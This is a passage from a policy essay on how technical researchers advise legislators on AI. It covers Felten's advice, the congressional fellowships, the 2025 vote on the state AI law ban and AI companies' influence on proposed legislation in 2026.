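More recent studies test the advice less directly. A team in Texas adapted the congressional programme for the state legislature, and *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* (2025) evaluates the training the team gave researchers, not the effect on lawmakers. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025) asked why governments adopt programmes with weak evidence, using the case of a Japanese scheme that encourages exercise through charitable incentives.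 When policymakers chose between hypothetical programmes, they cared about how many extra steps people would walk, but also about other outcomes. An adviser who reports only the step count may be accurate but leave out what the official mainly wants to know.

The Brazilian result suggests that the head of a World Bank research group overstated the case in declaring that "Dissemination is dead", meaning that papers, conference talks and policy briefs rarely change policy by themselves. Mohan and White (2025) quote the remark in *Enhancing Policy Impact Through Knowledge Translation*.

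### Who chooses the options?

Felten's procedure gives experts a great deal of power. In 2012 he suggested that they help officials "eliminate options that are really undesirable", but officials cannot choose an option they have never heard of. A drone manufacturer might accurately describe the consequences of a ban, a registration scheme and a voluntary code, but leave out compulsory insurance because it would cost the company most.

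An expert's choice of comparison matters too. Ashkan Soltani, another former FTC chief technologist, told Gaynor that sending an email could be like making a phone call, talking on a secure line or shouting out of a window. Listeners who don't know the technology will use whichever comparison they hear to judge how much legal protection email deserves.

Felten's defence is that the sum on his slides includes the expert's knowledge but not the expert's preferences. Options should drop out because they fail the official's tests, and over repeated meetings the official can notice an adviser who cheats. Packt Hub's summary instead describes researchers combining policymakers' knowledge and preferences with their own. The slides are better evidence of what Felten meant, but the summary's mistake shows how easily an adviser's preferences can enter the process.

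Lobbyists are a harder problem for this defence because they already follow the procedure. They learn what officials want, offer options and build trust over years. Mayer said they are fluent in the language of Washington and that agencies and members of Congress keep inviting them back, "however biased that advice might be", in Gaynor's words. Felten's method makes advice effective whether or not it is honest, and an official at level two of his scale couldn't tell which it was. The Bennett School (2018), a public policy school at Cambridge, warned for this reason that translating between technologists and officials "is not a neutral exercise", and that governments should not depend on industry to do it.

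The political scientist Roger Pielke addressed the same problem in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished an "issue advocate", who tries to narrow a decision maker's choices towards a favoured outcome, from an "honest broker", who tries to widen the choices or at least make them clear. Like Felten, Pielke used the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. Pielke's honest broker provides a guide to all the restaurants and lets the visitor narrow them down, whereas Felten's helpful friend asks questions and narrows the choices for the visitor.

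Both approaches have drawbacks. A complete guide protects the visitor from the bias of a friend who owns a restaurant, but on a complicated subject it starts to resemble the brain dump Felten warned against. Pielke thought a group of experts with varied views could play the honest broker more easily than one person, since some members would notice what others had left out. A researcher working alone can still provide some of the same protection by telling the official about their funding, which options they removed, and why.

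Financial pressure affects campaign groups as well as companies. Landau recalls a campaign group that urged her and her co-authors to publish a paper quickly and offered to take them round Congress to present it. The group then realised that one point might upset its funders and asked Landau and her co-authors to stop the briefings and withdraw the paper, but they refused.

Some legislators would like more independent help. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, members interviewed about health policy thought closer ties with universities would make them less reliant on lobbyists, and one wished academics "contacted us more". In machine learning, universities are not always independent of industry, and some of Felten's listeners worked for the companies that new AI laws would regulate. A legislator who took advice from those employees would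 have good reason to ask someone else what was missing from the list.

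## Researchers in government and AI legislation, 2019 to 2026

Felten ended the Montreal talk with three requests to researchers, each on its own slide: "need boots on the ground", "create a career path" and "build incentives". According to Packt Hub, he meant that most researchers could stay in their labs, but some had to become advisers or civil servants on behalf of the rest. Researchers also needed a way to move between research and government. Universities had to value government work as part of an academic career, because very few people would do it if they had to sacrifice their careers.

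Felten risked less by going into government than many of his listeners would. He was already a full professor when he first went to Washington, and Princeton gave him leave. On the day of the talk he also sat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors how US intelligence agencies treat people's rights, although his title slide mentioned only his Princeton posts. He had joined the board in October 2018, according to the *Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit he later brought. His career shows that a senior academic can combine research and government work, but it is little evidence that a researcher who still needs a permanent job could do the same.

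A year later the security expert Bruce Schneier made almost the same requests in *Technology and Policymakers*, dividing the problem into supply and demand. Too few technologists wanted to work on policy, and legislatures, agencies and campaign groups offered too few posts. He thought the lack of posts was the more immediate problem, but expected the lack of interested technologists to be the bigger one in the long run. His model was the legal profession, where no firm thinks less of a lawyer who spends two years on public-interest work.

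### Fellows in Congress

The clearest numbers come from TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices for about a year. It started with two fellows in 2016 and had six in 2018. It placed 14 in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025), but placed 15 (Khan, 2026). Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* puts the total since 2015 at nearly 140, while *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders* (2026), from Georgetown's McCourt School, gives a total of 146.

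The 2026 class has one fellow for every 36 of Congress's 535 voting members. Not all the fellows are the kind of people Felten was addressing at NeurIPS. Khan says TechCongress used to look for science and engineering backgrounds, but widened its definition of a technologist as technology spread into housing, health and other policy areas. It has since accepted journalists, geneticists and economists.

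One of the programme's larger effects came from a temporary scheme in 2020, which sent a special group of fellows to help Congress with its own digital services during the pandemic. Georgetown's McCourt School reports that Congress then created the House Digital Service, the first office of its kind in a US legislature.

The best source on the fellows' work is Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation that TechCongress commissioned. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven of the fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and only two had worked on bills. One fellow thought the letters could shame a recipient into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate.

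Fellows and supervisors valued having the fellows present when lobbyists and other visitors came to the office. Shorr calls the fellows "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". An official can't tell what an adviser with a stake in the issue has left out, but a fellow on the official's staff might notice, though only within the fellow's expertise. One fellow disagreed with two others on a subject he knew well, and became more careful about subjects he didn't.

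Another fellow doubted that technical knowledge mattered much, and attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist". The offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz kept their fellows as permanent staff, which is better evidence of usefulness than praise in an interview. But Shorr did not try to find the programme's weaknesses and had no comparison group, so the evaluation can't show whether these offices made better policy.

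### A machine learning researcher in the Senate

Kiri Wagstaff had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory when she joined a different fellowship, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). According to her slides for a 2025 summer school, *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025), she interviewed on 15 August 2023, received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. She was one of six AI specialists in a "rapid response" group and worked for Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

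Wagstaff analysed other people's AI bills, met companies and constituents, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She also listed possible bills and asked Kelly which mattered most to him, which is close to the procedure Felten recommended.

One idea became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which proposed a national strategy and a public campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Wagstaff had written many research papers but never a bill. She needed a Republican to lead it with Kelly, preferably someone on the Senate's commerce committee. Some offices were busy with another AI topic, one pointed out that Kelly wasn't on that committee, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff's flight.

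That Congress ended without passing the bill. In May 2025 Kelly, Rounds, Schatz and a fourth senator introduced a new bill that merged it with a similar proposal. It kept a five-year campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money. Those compromises probably made the bill easier to support. In July 2025 it was awaiting action by the commerce committee.

Wagstaff still tells researchers that one person can have a large influence, and she says Congress is "hungry for technical expertise". Her best evidence is that AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. If that is typical, the shortage had changed since Schneier wrote, and offices now wanted more scientists than the programme could send.

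There is less evidence that universities reward this work. Serena Booth, a member of Wagstaff's group, is one encouraging case. She was a professor by 2025 and had just published a paper at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, arguing for consumer protection as a defence against unsafe AI. Publications at such conferences help academics win jobs and promotion, and ICML has a track for position papers, so researchers can get ordinary academic credit for a policy argument. But the track rewards writing about policy, and a researcher who spends a year finding a co-sponsor for a bill may still have nothing to publish.

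### The Digital Service and the privacy board

In Montreal, Felten cited the US Digital Service as a place where technical people could serve. He had told Princeton University in 2017 how it grew out of the repair of HealthCare.gov. Officials wanted enough engineers to handle several emergencies at once and to step in before a system was in serious trouble. The service grew to more than 200 people. One team went to the Department of Veterans Affairs, where a huge backlog of health claims shrank after the engineers automated some of the work and helped simplify the rest.

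On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk. On 25 February, the Associated Press reported that 21 of the remaining staff had resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to dismantle public services.

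The DOGE project is an awkward case for Felten's slogan "We need to be in the room," because it too brought software engineers into government and gave them unusual access to its systems. Judged only by the number of technical people in government, it might look like a success. But Felten's advice also requires them to learn what an agency knows and wants before changing things, and the staff who resigned evidently thought the new leadership had other priorities.

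Felten lost his seat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. His term ran until 29 January, and the law allowed him to stay for up to another year while the Senate considered a successor. On 21 January the White House told him and another member, Travis LeBlanc, to resign within two days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Both refused, and Trump, who had first nominated them, removed them.

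Trump also dismissed a third Democrat. The board needs three members to make formal decisions, and Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that only one was left. Felten and LeBlanc sued, alleging that the dismissals were meant to stop Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy.

They won at first, when Judge Reggie Walton ruled on 21 May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. The board's statute does not expressly prevent the president from dismissing members, but Walton thought Congress had implied some protection by creating an independent, expert body. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his ruling while it considered the case. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three of its judges wrote that Congress must state such a limit clearly.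 Courts had occasionally inferred one for bodies that decide legal cases, but Felten's board only analyses government actions and gives advice.

Being an adviser was thus a disadvantage for Felten. An official who can dismiss an adviser at any time can also get rid of unwelcome advice, and the trust an adviser builds over years with one administration may be of no use under the next.

Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission, where Felten had his first government job. The Supreme Court ruled for Trump six to three in June 2026. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that the president may now dismiss the commissioners at will,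 although their statute had allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

Felten's claim looks weaker after that decision, since his board's statute never contained such a protection. The one remaining argument is that a board that only gives advice might not carry executive power, since Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates does. The matter was apparently still open on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, asked the court to side with the dismissed members. Felten could not have returned in any case, because his extra year would have run out by 29 January 2026.

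### The vote on state AI laws

Later AI laws can be compared with Felten's account of how legislators vote, although his slides do not forecast any particular AI rules. Many of the passed AI measures that Wagstaff lists were small parts of much larger bills on defence, aviation or fire services. The biggest AI dispute of 2025 was also about one part of a large package.

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill covering taxes, immigration and much else. The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May 2025, without a separate vote on the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The final law still funded AI, including about $1.4 billion for military uses, according to Wagstaff.

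Suppose a member valued the rest of the bill at 5 and the ban at −2. The member would vote for the package, which is worth 3, but would also vote to remove the ban, because that raises the value to 5. The two votes are consistent, and they result from the ordinary bundling that Jones and Christakis had warned about in January.

The budget bill differs from Felten's example with Alice, Bob and Charlie. It would fit the example only if a majority had supported the AI ban and the rest of the bill separately but rejected them together.

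The model also assumes that voters know what is in a bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said after the House vote that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Knowing about it would have mattered a great deal to her, whatever her constituents thought. The bill passed by one vote, so hers could have defeated it unless party leaders had found another.

The 99–1 vote probably exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove the ban after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Felten had warned that "legislators make deals", and Cruz's vote is an example of why it is risky to infer a legislator's opinion from a single vote.

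### Who advised governments in late 2026

By late 2026 much of the most visible advice on AI legislation came from AI companies and their employees. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the employee petitions of 2018, this letter went to the government, but it involved much less contact than the repeated conversations Felten recommended.

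Their employers had more direct access. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

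Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, people who tested models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, reviving part of the previous year's dispute. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

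A company that drafts a bill gives an official policy options and also chooses the exact wording. Staff short of time may start from that wording, and it takes expertise to notice that a demanding standard of proof can make a power to block models hard to use. An independent technologist in a congressional office could spot such problems.

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan that included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it for its own benefit, for instance by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford.

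Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. At the time, Amodei replied that the company had supported SB 53, a California law that exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge of crushing small competitors. It doesn't address the possibility that large companies will accept regulation but shape it so that it requires little of them, which is closer to what safety advocates disliked in the leaked bill. Sacks and the safety advocates both distrusted Anthropic's influence, but Sacks thought its proposals would regulate too much, while the safety advocates thought they would regulate too little. Neither complaint shows that the proposals are bad, and legislators would need advice from people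 with less at stake to find out whether they are.

### Slow trust and fast progress

Ten months before the Montreal talk, Felten gave the Grafstein Lecture at the University of Toronto. *Princeton's Prof. Edward Felten gave the 2018 Grafstein Lecture* (Yau, 2018) reports that he expected AI to overtake people at different tasks at different times, in a transition "over the course of decades". He argued that AI was a collection of different solutions for different tasks rather than a single thing.

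Felten was also sceptical of an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines will design successively better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. Improvement in each generation doesn't guarantee an explosion. If the gain in ability halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the last but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Felten put the burden of proof on those who thought an explosion was near.

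Felten's mathematical point still holds, but "decades" now looks far too long for some kinds of intellectual work. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, leading models scored below 1 percent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The same general models also write software and work as agents, so the idea of separate solutions for separate tasks is outdated.

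The prediction "uneven" was more accurate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. AI does a growing share of AI research, but this result does not suggest that it can yet continue that research without people.

Felten's advice to build trust through repeated meetings seems badly suited to this pace. Eleven months passed between Wagstaff's arrival and the introduction of her bill, longer than it took for ARC-AGI-3 to go from nearly unsolved to solved. An adviser who spends two years learning how the Senate works may also lose touch with a field that has changed completely. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release, so the people with the most recent knowledge are often their employees,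 whose independence legislators have the most reason to question.

In Wagstaff's case, the legislation took longer than building trust. She was in Washington about two weeks after her interview, and Shorr found that TechCongress fellows could take on significant responsibility within two months. Fast progress in AI also makes existing relationships more valuable, because a senator who has to respond to a surprising new model within days will call someone familiar. If no independent researcher has built that relationship, a lobbyist probably has.

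Amodei's November plan would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. An adviser already working in a Senate office could use that time to learn what the model can do and explain the options. Someone who applied on the first day, and moved as quickly as Wagstaff and Shorr's fellows did, would be ready at about the time the wait ended.
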